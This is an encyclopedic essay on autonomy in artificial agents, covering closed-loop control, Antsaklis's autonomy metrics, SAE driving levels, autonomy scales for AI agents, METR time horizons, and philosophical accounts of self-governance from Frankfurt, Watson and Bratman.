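# Autonomy in artificial agents: closed-loop control, self-governance and self-supervision

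## What "autonomous" means to engineers and to philosophers

Autonomy is the capacity of an agent or system to run itself. Engineers and philosophers mean different things by the word, so they can disagree about whether a self-driving taxi is autonomous without either being wrong about the car. An engineer calls the taxi autonomous because it steers, brakes, changes lanes and pulls onto the shoulder after a fault with nobody at the wheel. A philosopher calls it automatic because a passenger chose the destination, and the manufacturer and its regulators settled what counts as good driving, including how much room to leave a cyclist, when to give way and how hard to brake for a plastic bag.

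Engineers use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, which is achieving given goals under uncertainty without outside intervention. The control theorist Panos Antsaklis defines autonomy in much this way. Philosophers mean self-governance, in which an agent acts on standards or motives that count as its own, and they have several rival accounts of what makes a motive count as one's own.

The philosophical sense of "autonomous" is closer to the word's original meaning. The word combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and Greek writers used it to describe cities that lived under their own laws rather than those of a stronger power. Immanuel Kant later applied the idea to the individual will, which he held is subject to laws it gives itself. The political sense is still in use. In *Limits of Autonomy*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) describes a nation's autonomy as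 how far it controls what happens within its borders, and adds that no nation has full autonomy because other nations share its borders and ecosystem and affect its costs.

### Controllers, set points and supervisors

James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine at a steady speed, illustrates most of the engineering vocabulary. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The engine is the controlled system, and the governor is the controller, the part that acts on it. Feedback is the return of information about the engine's speed to the valve, through the movement of the balls. The set point is the speed the governor works to restore. Closed-loop control means measuring an output, comparing it with a target and acting to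 reduce the difference.

The governor cannot choose its set point. The mill's engineer sets it by adjusting the linkage. He also listens for trouble and shuts the engine down if the governor sticks, which makes him a supervisor, a process or agent that monitors another against a standard and can correct it. A second machine could do the same job. A vandal can also shut the engine down, but only the mill's owner and the people who work for him have the authority to do so. A higher authority is someone or something outside an agent that is entitled to set its standards or overrule it.

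If the engineer is careless, the owner hires an inspector to check on him, and then somebody has to check the inspector. If every supervisor needs another supervisor, the chain has no last member. This is a regress, a series in which each step calls for another of the same kind.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why it matters where designers put these roles. The philosopher Michael Wheeler recounts it in *Autonomy*, drawing on the US accident investigators' preliminary report. An Uber test car in self-driving mode detected a pedestrian six seconds before it hit her. The software classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle (she was pushing one). About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed emergency braking, but none was available automatically. Uber's engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car brake erratically,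 and the company had also switched off the manufacturer's own braking system so that it would not conflict with the self-driving system. The car had feedback and a standard, and it eventually reached the correct verdict, but its designers had left emergency braking to the safety driver.

### What "no one else controls it" can mean

People often explain autonomy by saying that no one else controls the thing in question. This can mean any of the following:

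- No one intervenes while it operates.
- Its goals have no outside source.
- No one is entitled to overrule it.

Engineers usually define autonomy by the absence of human intervention. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short guide for people who work on the law of autonomous machines, defines technological autonomy as performing a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Autonomy in this sense is always independence from some person, and it describes particular functions of a machine more than the machine as a whole. A simple autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude, a better one plots the route around obstacles, and some can land the aircraft, but people still refuel it. One can measure the degree of autonomy by how often the pilot has to step in, or by how general an instruction the system can accept. "Fly from Melbourne to Brisbane" leaves more for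 the machine to work out than a list of coordinates, altitudes and airspeeds does.

Autonomy depends as much on a machine's surroundings as on the machine itself. Assembly-line robots have long worked without human guidance, but the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig points out in *Fully autonomous AI* that they could do so only because people had meticulously prepared the space around them. An open road is not prepared in this way, which is why the engineering definition includes uncertainty.

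An agent can operate without human intervention and still pursue goals that someone else set. Totschnig's fuller article, *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), notes that AI researchers assume an agent with a fixed goal or "utility function", a rule that scores outcomes and by which its actions are measured. He finds this notion of autonomy "oddly weak" compared with the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have genuine autonomy, partly because they work within the bounds of pre-programmed objectives. An engineer could accept this and still call the taxi autonomous.

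*J3016* (2021), in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation, separates the task of driving from decisions about the trip. Steering, braking, changing lanes and choosing a suitable speed are part of what it calls the dynamic driving task. Deciding whether, when and where to go is not, even when navigation software does part of the work. In a fleet of driverless taxis, the software may also select the destinations, but it does so for purposes that a human dispatcher or a dispatching company has defined. The car's goal therefore still comes from outside the car, though one step further back.

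Taken literally, though, "no outside source" would rule out humans too, since everyone gets some goals from parents, schools and advertisers. Philosophers have mostly required something weaker. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), describes the autonomous person as one whose directing desires and considerations are "not simply imposed externally" but belong in some way to her authentic self. He distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on her desires.

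Autonomy can also mean an entitlement. Joel Feinberg, whom Christman cites, counted at least four things that philosophers call autonomy: the ability to run one's own life, the state of actually running it, an ideal that a person tries to live up to, and the rights that make her sovereign over herself. These rights limit what others may do to her, regardless of what they are able to do. For example, a surgeon has no right to sedate an unwilling patient, even if it would be easy.

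Driving automation provides the reverse case, in which people keep the right to take over but briefly lack the power to do so. SAE International allows that a highly automated car in a tight curve, or in a fast convoy with small gaps, may delay handing over the driving to a human who asks for it until the handover is safe. The delay does not give the car a right to refuse. This is one reason SAE International discourages using the word "control" loosely. Saying that a driver does not have control may wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority.

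Other cases also show that one of the three kinds of independence can exist without another. A space probe behind a planet runs without intervention, but its goals come from Earth, and its operators keep the right to command it when it regains radio contact. A man who cannot dress or travel without an assistant needs intervention all day, but his goals are his own. If every human being vanished tonight, a thermostat would have no higher authority with a right to overrule it, but it would keep holding the temperature its owner had chosen for as long as the power lasted, which does not resemble self-governance.

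### The quarrel over the word

Some engineers want to stop using the word "autonomous". SAE International lists it as a deprecated term for two reasons. First, robotics researchers originally used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it later came to mean only "automated". This broader usage obscures whether a car depends on communication with outside systems, in which case SAE International would call it cooperative. Second, in law, autonomy means self-governance, and SAE International holds that even the most advanced driving systems are not self-governing because they operate on algorithms and otherwise obey their users' commands. An engineer named Nicols gave the trade publication Mobility Engineering the same explanation, saying the word suggests that the car has its own decision-making process, "almost like a self-governance".

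The remark about algorithms adds little to that argument. If human minds are also mechanisms of some kind, as many philosophers and psychologists believe, then running on a mechanism cannot be what disqualifies the car. The better reason is that the car obeys its users, which is a matter of goals and authority.

Irina Spiegel's *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an objection from philosophers that engineers confuse autonomy, in which a being prescribes the rules of its own action, with automaticity, in which an automaton follows movements that someone else has programmed. Spiegel doubts that the boundary is sharp, because learning algorithms operate more independently of their programmers than a coffee machine does. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) attribute the problem to the two sides making different kinds of statement. Technical uses of "autonomous" describe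 how a device works, whereas the word is normative when applied to human lives and societies, where it bears on how others ought to treat a person. A reader who misses this difference can mistake a description of a machine for a claim about its standing.

There is a little evidence that the label also depends on what onlookers can see. Bryson, who calls robots that determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth", reports pilot results in which people with a more transparent view of a robot understood it better and perceived it as less autonomous. Pilot results are weak evidence, but these fit the suspicion that some of what people call autonomy in a machine is their own ignorance of how it works.

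### Control as the common core

Wheeler thinks that the two senses belong together. In machines, he argues, governance simply means control, as in Watt's governor, and self-governance is control over oneself or some relevant part of one's activity.

Wheeler's negative argument starts from the idea that, roughly, an entity lacks autonomy when external causes control its behaviour or its destiny. He refines this idea with two points from Daniel Dennett. First, an agent can control something without controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer who bends a free kick to allow for the wind controls the shot without controlling the weather. Second, an agent can give up control on purpose and remain autonomous, as when two tennis players spin a racquet to decide who serves.

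The positive argument is that control comes in several varieties, each of which a machine can have to a greater or lesser extent. Wheeler takes three from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- how far an agent's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour
- how far those mechanisms are self-generated and not the work of an outside designer
- how far the agent can reflect on the mechanisms and modify them

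Self-generation is the least familiar idea on the list. Wheeler illustrates it with Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of flocking, in which each virtual bird followed three local rules, roughly to avoid crowding the others, stay near them and match their speed. The flock held together around obstacles although nothing directed it as a whole. Boden's three varieties of autonomy serve as dimensions, and any agent has a position on each. The taxi and a reflective adult therefore differ in degree, and the milder autonomy of existing machines is continuous with full autonomy.

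Wheeler concedes that Boden's axes do not extend to full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience, and he asks what would establish that the plan is the agent's *own*. He then replaces this with a question he calls perhaps less daunting, whether a machine could add new beliefs, desires and values to the set that governs its behaviour. He suggests that it might do so by Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. But if the machine revised its values by a rule that its designers installed, we could ask whether that rule was the machine's own.

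Control connects the two senses of autonomy, but it is only part of self-governance. A machine with more control over its own behaviour is closer to operating without intervention, and the ability to modify its own mechanisms may bring it somewhat closer to having its own goals. Self-governance also involves entitlement, which does not depend on how much control an agent has. A hijacker in complete control of an aircraft has no authority over it, and patients keep the right to refuse surgery even while they are asleep and control nothing.

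### From autonomy to responsibility

Confusing the senses of "autonomous" does most harm when someone asks whom to blame. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman distinguished three ways in which a machine might be an agent. It may causally affect what happens, act on a person's behalf, as trading software now does in place of a stockbroker, or be autonomous. They divided autonomy into an engineering sense, operating independently of human control, and a moral sense, choosing freely how to act. Machines can be autonomous in the engineering sense, but Johnson and Noorman reserved the moral sense for human beings and warned that confusing the two could have moral consequences. On their view, a traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same function but are not morally the same.

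Fabio Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, accepts the first two kinds of agency and objects to the third in both its senses. He challenges the engineering sense with Richard Alterman's argument that developers repeatedly run a system and fix its errors, so any intelligence it shows is the product of a joint practice of people and machine. Tollon concludes that if autonomy means independence from human control, the word refers to nothing at the level of design. His argument does not rule out a definition based only on real-time interaction, because that definition does not depend on who built or repaired the system. Tollon himself allows that the word may still apply when people describe how a system behaves.

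His objection to the moral sense is better. Johnson's version assumes that human decisions escape determinism, a contested position about free will, so anyone who adopts her vocabulary takes on that dispute. The vocabulary also encourages people to infer moral responsibility from autonomy. Robert Sparrow, in an article on military robots, wrote that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". Tollon replies with the example of a drone that flies to a location programmed by a human and attacks without further help. The people there turn out to be civilians. The drone was autonomous in the engineering sense, but no one would hold it morally responsible, because the error was human.

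Johnson and Noorman would agree with Tollon about the drone, since they too deny that operational independence makes something a moral agent. They still disagree with him about whether a careful qualifier is enough to distinguish the senses of "autonomous", and whether moral autonomy requires free will. Tollon mentions accounts that don't require it, such as those based on the ability to govern oneself or to act in accordance with one's aims. His example is easy because the human mistake is obvious. It would be harder to say whom to blame if the drone had selected its own target and no one could find a human error.

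Accounts that replace free will with self-governance have their own difficulty, because if governing needs a supervisor, that supervisor seems to need one too. In the taxi, the chain of supervision ends with people. Engineers monitor the software, a company answers for the engineers, and regulators can take the cars off the road. A self-governing agent cannot leave the final check to someone else, at least if self-governance excludes a higher authority. Some part of it must apparently monitor the rest against a standard, and that part can go wrong too. The chain might continue without end, stop at a part that nothing checks, or form a circle in which the parts check one another. Or governing might need no supervisor, just as Reynolds's flock needed no leader.

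## Autonomy as closed-loop control

Engineers call a system autonomous only relative to a job and a set of conditions. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), Antsaklis defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties in the system and its environment, if it can achieve every goal despite all those uncertainties and without external intervention. He compares the word with "optimal", which means little without a quantity to minimise and a set of constraints. An autopilot that holds its heading in gusty wind is autonomous for that goal under those gusts, but it may not be able to land in fog.

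Autonomy would be easy without uncertainty. Designers who knew exactly how a machine and its surroundings would behave could work out every action beforehand and store the list. Engineers call this open-loop control, since no information about the result returns to the controller. Antsaklis explains in an earlier report, *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited* (2011), that an open-loop system has no protection against disturbances or changes in the machine's properties, whereas feedback compensates for both.

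He concludes that every autonomous system is a control system, because it has goals and a mechanism for reaching them under uncertainty. He uses "control" broadly, for any decision mechanism, typically with sensors and feedback, that makes a process reach desired goals. This includes planning, learning and fault diagnosis.

This inference has a gap because the definition deliberately leaves out how a system achieves its goals. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl settles at the bottom, and settles there again after a nudge. If the goal is "rest at the bottom" and the uncertainties are the starting point and the nudges, the marble technically meets the definition with no sensor or controller. Antsaklis would presumably answer that a marble has no goals. That is reasonable, but the definition then depends on an account of what it is to have a goal, which it does not include. The gap rarely matters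 to engineers, because their customers specify the goals and their machines can seldom reach them without sensors and controllers.

### A car on a hill

Cruise control shows what feedback adds. Suppose a driver wants to travel at 100 km/h, and one throttle setting gives exactly that speed on a level road. The car then reaches a hill. Without feedback, the throttle stays at that setting and the car slows to 80 km/h.

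Now let the controller measure the speed and open the throttle further in proportion to the shortfall. The strength of this response is the loop gain. At a loop gain of 9, each km/h of shortfall brings enough extra throttle to add 9 km/h. Let *e* be the shortfall once the speed has settled. It equals the 20 km/h that the hill takes away minus the 9*e* that the extra throttle gives back:

*e* = 20 − 9*e*, so *e* = 20/(1 + 9) = 2 km/h.

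The car climbs at 98 km/h, 2 km/h below its target. Some shortfall has to remain because without it the extra throttle would disappear and the hill would slow the car again. A loop gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.2 km/h, but sensors and engines respond with a delay, and a controller that reacts too strongly to old measurements makes the speed swing above and below the target. James Clerk Maxwell used differential equations in 1868 to explain instability in Watt's governor. Rather than raising the gain, engineers usually remove the last 2 km/h by adding a response to the error accumulated over time.

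Suppose the driver raises the set point from 100 to 160. If the engine has the power and the hill would still slow the car by 20 km/h without correction, the same arithmetic gives an error of 2 km/h, and the car climbs at 158. This would happen on a village street as readily as on a motorway, because the controller computes the difference between the target and the measured speed, and nothing in the loop assesses the target.

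### Measuring the level of autonomy

Antsaklis defines the level of autonomy, L, as a product:

L = M(G) × M(U)

M(G) measures the goals by their number, complexity and importance, and M(U) measures the uncertainties by their number, size and frequency. He also describes the product as performance times robustness.

Suppose the car's goal is to stay within 5 km/h of the set speed. Without feedback, it can handle only hills that would slow it by up to 5 km/h. With a loop gain of 9, it can handle hills that would otherwise slow it by up to 50 km/h, if the engine is strong enough. For a stricter tolerance of 1 km/h, the limits are 1 and 10 km/h. Let M(G) be one divided by the tolerance, and M(U) the speed the car would lose without feedback on the worst hill it can handle. L is then 1 without feedback and 10 with it, whatever the tolerance. Tightening a given system's goal reduces the uncertainty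 it can handle, as Antsaklis says it should.

The neatness comes from a convenient choice of measures. Antsaklis tries the formula on the six SAE levels of driving automation, where the goal is always to drive as well as a human under normal road conditions, so that M(G) stays at 10. He then offers an alternative formula that divides by a measure of the outside interventions the system needs, M(I). If M(I) is simply 1/M(U), the two formulas must agree. But he notes that one could also space the interventions evenly, which gives quite different scores:

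| SAE level | M(U) | L from uncertainties | M(I), evenly spaced | L from interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

Both calculations put the cars in the same order, but the distances between them differ. A level 4 car is four-fifths of the way to full autonomy in one calculation and a twentieth of the way in the other. All of these inputs are stipulated rather than measured, so L is best treated as a ranking. Even the ranking becomes less reliable when systems have different goals, because someone must then decide how much each goal matters.

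### Who assigns the set point

Engineers raise a system's autonomy by adding layers above the basic loop. The cruise control described so far is a fixed feedback controller, which can compensate for hills but is much less effective when the car itself changes. If the engine loses half its pull, the same throttle openings produce half as much speed, and the speed shortfall on the same hill grows from 2 km/h to almost 13 km/h.

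An adaptive controller adds a layer that estimates how the engine now responds and adjusts the controller to match. Once this layer has doubled the throttle for every speed, the error returns to 2 km/h, if the throttle can open that far. The system now tolerates a larger set of uncertainties, so it has a higher level of autonomy.

Adaptation doesn't help if the measurements are wrong. Suppose the speedometer reads 5 km/h low on a level road. The loop settles with the car travelling at 104.5 km/h while the instrument reads 99.5, so the controller registers an error of only half a km/h. A fault-diagnosis layer could compare the speedometer with a satellite reading, identify the bad sensor and switch to the good one. For spacecraft, Antsaklis wants a controller that can detect, isolate and identify a failure, contain it if possible, and then design a new control law if the old one no longer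 works. (The diagnosis layer can fail too.)

None of these layers chooses the target speed. Antsaklis gives the example of a steel mill where that choice is also automated. Regulators on the first level of automation keep each roller turning at its set speed. On the second level, a scheduling program assigns those speeds, as a foreman used to, based on current orders, maintenance schedules, costs and which machines are available.

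But the scheduling program needs a criterion for choosing between sets of speeds, such as filling the orders at the lowest cost. That criterion is the program's own target, and either someone fixed it or a further layer assigns it. Adding a layer therefore explains where the layer below gets its target, but not where the new layer gets its own.

The spacecraft architecture that Antsaklis and his colleagues developed in the 1980s has three levels. When a pilot wants to repair a satellite, the top level determines whether the repair is possible and assigns it to a particular robot, the middle level divides the job into movements, and the bottom level drives the motors. If the job needs two robot arms, designers can add a controller above them to coordinate the pair, and Antsaklis observes that they can do this recursively. The goal still comes from the pilot, however many levels they add.

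In a 1990s report, a task force of the IEEE Control Systems Society listed "autonomy in setting and achieving goals" as a mark of intelligent control. The report, excerpted in *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018), defines success as achieving sub-goals that support the system's ultimate goal. Setting goals in this sense means choosing the steps toward the final goal, and does not include changing that goal.

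One could also answer the question by redrawing the system's boundary. Antsaklis counts a car and its driver together as an autonomous system for keeping to a lane at a steady speed, because the pair needs no outside help, while the car's controls alone are only semi-autonomous. By the same reasoning, a steel mill sets its own targets if its managers are counted as part of it. This is a fair description of the firm, but it doesn't make the rollers' controllers any more autonomous.

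### Grading AI agents

AI agents are programs built around AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Researchers now grade their autonomy on scales similar to the one for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the role left to the user. Its example is an agent that has the same abilities and tools at every level and is always asked to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

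- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** User and agent draft a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
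- **Approver (level 4).** The agent returns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
- **Observer (level 5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and can do nothing else.

Since the agent's abilities are the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a level of autonomy separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a program that can only do sums has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. The levels describe the user's assigned role, which may differ from what the user actually does. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything is in practice an observer, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem.

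Their proposed test does not separate autonomy from capability as cleanly as their definition does. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the evaluator allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. But an agent can fail the first round because its developers made it stop and ask, or because it isn't capable enough. The evaluator can't tell which from the pass or fail result alone, but may be able to from the logs of the user's involvement.

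The user in this scheme can be another AI agent. A level 5 agent might get all its tasks from a second agent, which gets its own tasks from a person, much as the steel mill's regulators get their speeds from the scheduler.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the SAE levels directly. Their scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight or control. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. They do not see A.5 as a goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust.

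Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to generate one's own goals at the top of a separate scale of goal complexity, at GC.5, rather than on this autonomy scale. None of the four systems they profile reaches that level. The Waymo car reaches GC.4 because it balances safety, speed and comfort on the way to its destination. Separating the scales is sensible, but GC.5 still combines where a goal comes from with how complex it is. Because it also requires mastery of every lower level of complexity, the scheme has no level for a simple creature with one simple goal of its own.

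### How long a task an agent can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete unaided. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model tried each task about eight times, and METR then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

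Kwa and colleagues estimated the task-completion time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. METR extended the tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

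A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, however long the model itself takes. That is poor reliability for unsupervised work, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

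The most serious caveat is that the original suite consisted entirely of software and research work, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. The November update included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models continued to improve on tasks where a computer can check the answer but did worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

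The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His figures come from companies' own use of their products, not a controlled experiment, but the gap is in the direction that Antsaklis's definition implies, because U is smaller in a benchmark task with a clear statement and an automatic check than in office work. The time horizon mostly tracks the size of the goals a model can reach under mild uncertainty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise cite this kind of measurement as a guide to goal complexity, not autonomy. The evaluator also chooses every task, so a longer horizon is not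 evidence about where an agent's goals come from.

### A thermostat, an airport train and a bacterium

A simple thermostat meets the definition if the goal is to hold 20°C and the uncertainties are cold nights and open windows. If the goal is to keep a family comfortable using as little energy as possible, the same device falls short, because someone has to turn it down when everyone leaves and up again when they return. Antsaklis credits a smart thermostat with more autonomy because it uses occupancy sensors and a model of comfort to make those changes itself. The smart thermostat chooses the set point, but the household or the manufacturer still decides how to weigh comfort against energy use.

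Airport trains have run without drivers for years. Their tracks are fixed and passengers cannot get onto the rails, so the main uncertainty is how many people get on and off. Such a train is fully autonomous for its own goals and conditions, while a far more sophisticated car may not be autonomous on city streets. The train, like an assembly-line robot, succeeds largely because people prepared its surroundings. The definition accounts for this difference as long as one states the uncertainties, U, which advertisements for autonomous products tend to omit.

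The bacterium is the hardest of the three cases. Antsaklis says that it may reach a light under normal circumstances but needs outside help with unexpected obstacles, so it is autonomous for a small U. But nobody assigned it the goal of reaching the light. An observer inferred that goal from its behavior, and the definition would work just as well with any other goal the bacterium reliably achieves. Both the definition and the measure take G as given, whether it came from a customer, a designer, natural selection or the agent's own reflection.

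Antsaklis deliberately leaves out how autonomy is achieved, so that engineers can compare a clever machine with a simple one on results alone. He writes that "autonomy is the goal and intelligent means is one way to achieve it". He also sets aside autonomy for its own sake, because he thinks it is of no interest to people who want to build useful systems. This is the right choice for a buyer of steel mills, since a mill that chose for itself what to roll would be less useful.

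The formal definition also omits authority, with less comment, and keeps only ability. In 2011, Antsaklis explained "autonomous" as having both the ability and the authority for self-government, and he repeats much the same explanation in 2020 when he discusses the word's Greek roots. Authority reappears in his guidelines for spacecraft, where lower subsystems need a higher level's approval for some actions and human operators hold the ultimate override. A spacecraft under those rules can satisfy the definition perfectly, provided that its operators never need to use the override.

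## Autonomy as self-governance

Philosophers who write about self-governance usually begin with authority, which Antsaklis's formal definition leaves out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund argue that every agent has an authority over herself that comes from no law or office. Because nobody else can initiate her actions, nobody else can make up her mind for her. Even a woman who always follows her mother's advice has to decide to do so each time.

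If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone could fail to govern herself. Yet people do seem to fail, and philosophers most often cite addiction and brainwashing as examples. The puzzle does not come up in a steel mill, because the scheduling program and the regulators are separate, and an engineer can check whether the regulators follow the program. Nor does it come up in politics. In Buss and Westlund's example, an army dictates to a president which laws to approve, but the army and the president are two decision-makers, each with its own power. An addict overpowered by a craving is different, because both the craving and the decision to give in are her own.

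Garnett (2011), in *Taking the self out of self-rule*, finds the same puzzle in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates calls "master of oneself" an absurd phrase, since the master would also be the subject. Socrates resolves this by dividing the person into parts, so that a man is master of himself when the better part of him controls the worse. Most recent philosophers keep the division but think the ruling part has to be the one that is most truly *him*, even if it is nasty. Garnett mentions a torturer who experiences his occasional pangs of guilt as moments of weakness. If the guilt makes him falter, his better part has prevailed, but most theorists would call this a failure of self-rule.

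### Desires about desires

The best-known account of that part is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

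A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, but want never to act on it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in favour of it. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are what matter, and he calls a creature without any a wanton. A wanton has desires and acts on them but doesn't care which of them moves it. Frankfurt counts as wantons all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may still reason carefully about how to get what it wants.

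He then compares three drug addicts with the same physical addiction, which none of them can resist. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. Frankfurt argues that by taking that side, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take it is not his.

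The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Still, he takes the drug "of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt concludes that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

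Strictly speaking, the essay is about freedom, not autonomy. Knutzen (2020) points out in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* that Frankfurt extended the idea to autonomy later. By then, other philosophers had long been reading it as a theory of self-governance.

### Values and plans

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agreed with Frankfurt that a person's own will can obstruct him, but divided the person differently, into what he desires and what he values. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good outweighed by other considerations.

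Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and defensible life. Together with factual beliefs, these values produce judgments about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls the source of these judgments the valuational system. The motivational system is whatever actually moves the person to act. Someone is a free agent to the extent that their valuational system determines what they do.

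The line between them does not simply separate reason from appetite. A man may be averse to divorce because he was raised to think it wicked, even though he now sees no justification for staying married. Watson classes this aversion with hunger and anger, though it sounds like a value, because it persists regardless of the man's judgment. Enjoying a good dinner starts from an appetite but may be among the things he values most.

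Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is just another desire, and a person might be indifferent to that one too, which starts a regress. He also thinks Frankfurt misdescribes how people deliberate. Someone who gets an unexpected job offer in another country usually asks whether the job is worth taking, not which of her existing desires she would like to be moved by. She may never have wanted to live abroad until she judged it worthwhile, and any desire about her desires results from that judgment.

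Michael Bratman adds long-term plans to the agent's point of view. According to Buss and Westlund's summary, he does so because agents last through time and plans help make a person more than a sequence of passing mental states. A medical student who skips revision for a party may fully approve of her choice that evening, but it conflicts with a plan that has organised her life for years. A difficulty for this view is that people can change or abandon their plans. If the student sincerely decides at the party to give up medicine, she seems to be governing herself as much as when she enrolled.

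Buss and Westlund call all three accounts coherentist, because each makes autonomy depend on whether a motive agrees with some mental state that represents the agent's point of view. The accounts don't require that state to be sensible or to have any particular origin. A cult member could therefore count as autonomous if his indoctrination had supplied both the motive and his approval of it. Much of the later literature is about how to exclude such cases.

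### Reasons and reasoning

One response requires the agent to be in touch with reality. On reasons-responsive accounts, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Susan Wolf, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, requires that a person be able to form, assess and revise her values through an appreciation of "the True and the Good". John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require less. The agent must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that an observer could understand and is at least minimally grounded in reality. She must also see herself as an agent and accept that others may fairly blame or praise her. All three were writing about moral responsibility, but they suggest that someone who fails their tests does not govern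 herself.

These accounts do not require an autonomous agent to make any particular choice. Knutzen illustrates this with Adam and Eve, who can autonomously eat the fruit as long as they can appreciate the reasons for and against eating it.

It is less clear why a person who misreads the reasons should count as not governing herself, when she may just be governing herself badly. Buss and Westlund suggest that someone who wants in general to do what is justified, and who authorises an act only because she wrongly thinks it is justified, has in a sense not authorised what she is doing. But they then reject this account, using the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she is unfaithful. Even if he is too jealous to be capable of weighing the evidence, they argue, he is still the author of the killing and answerable for it.

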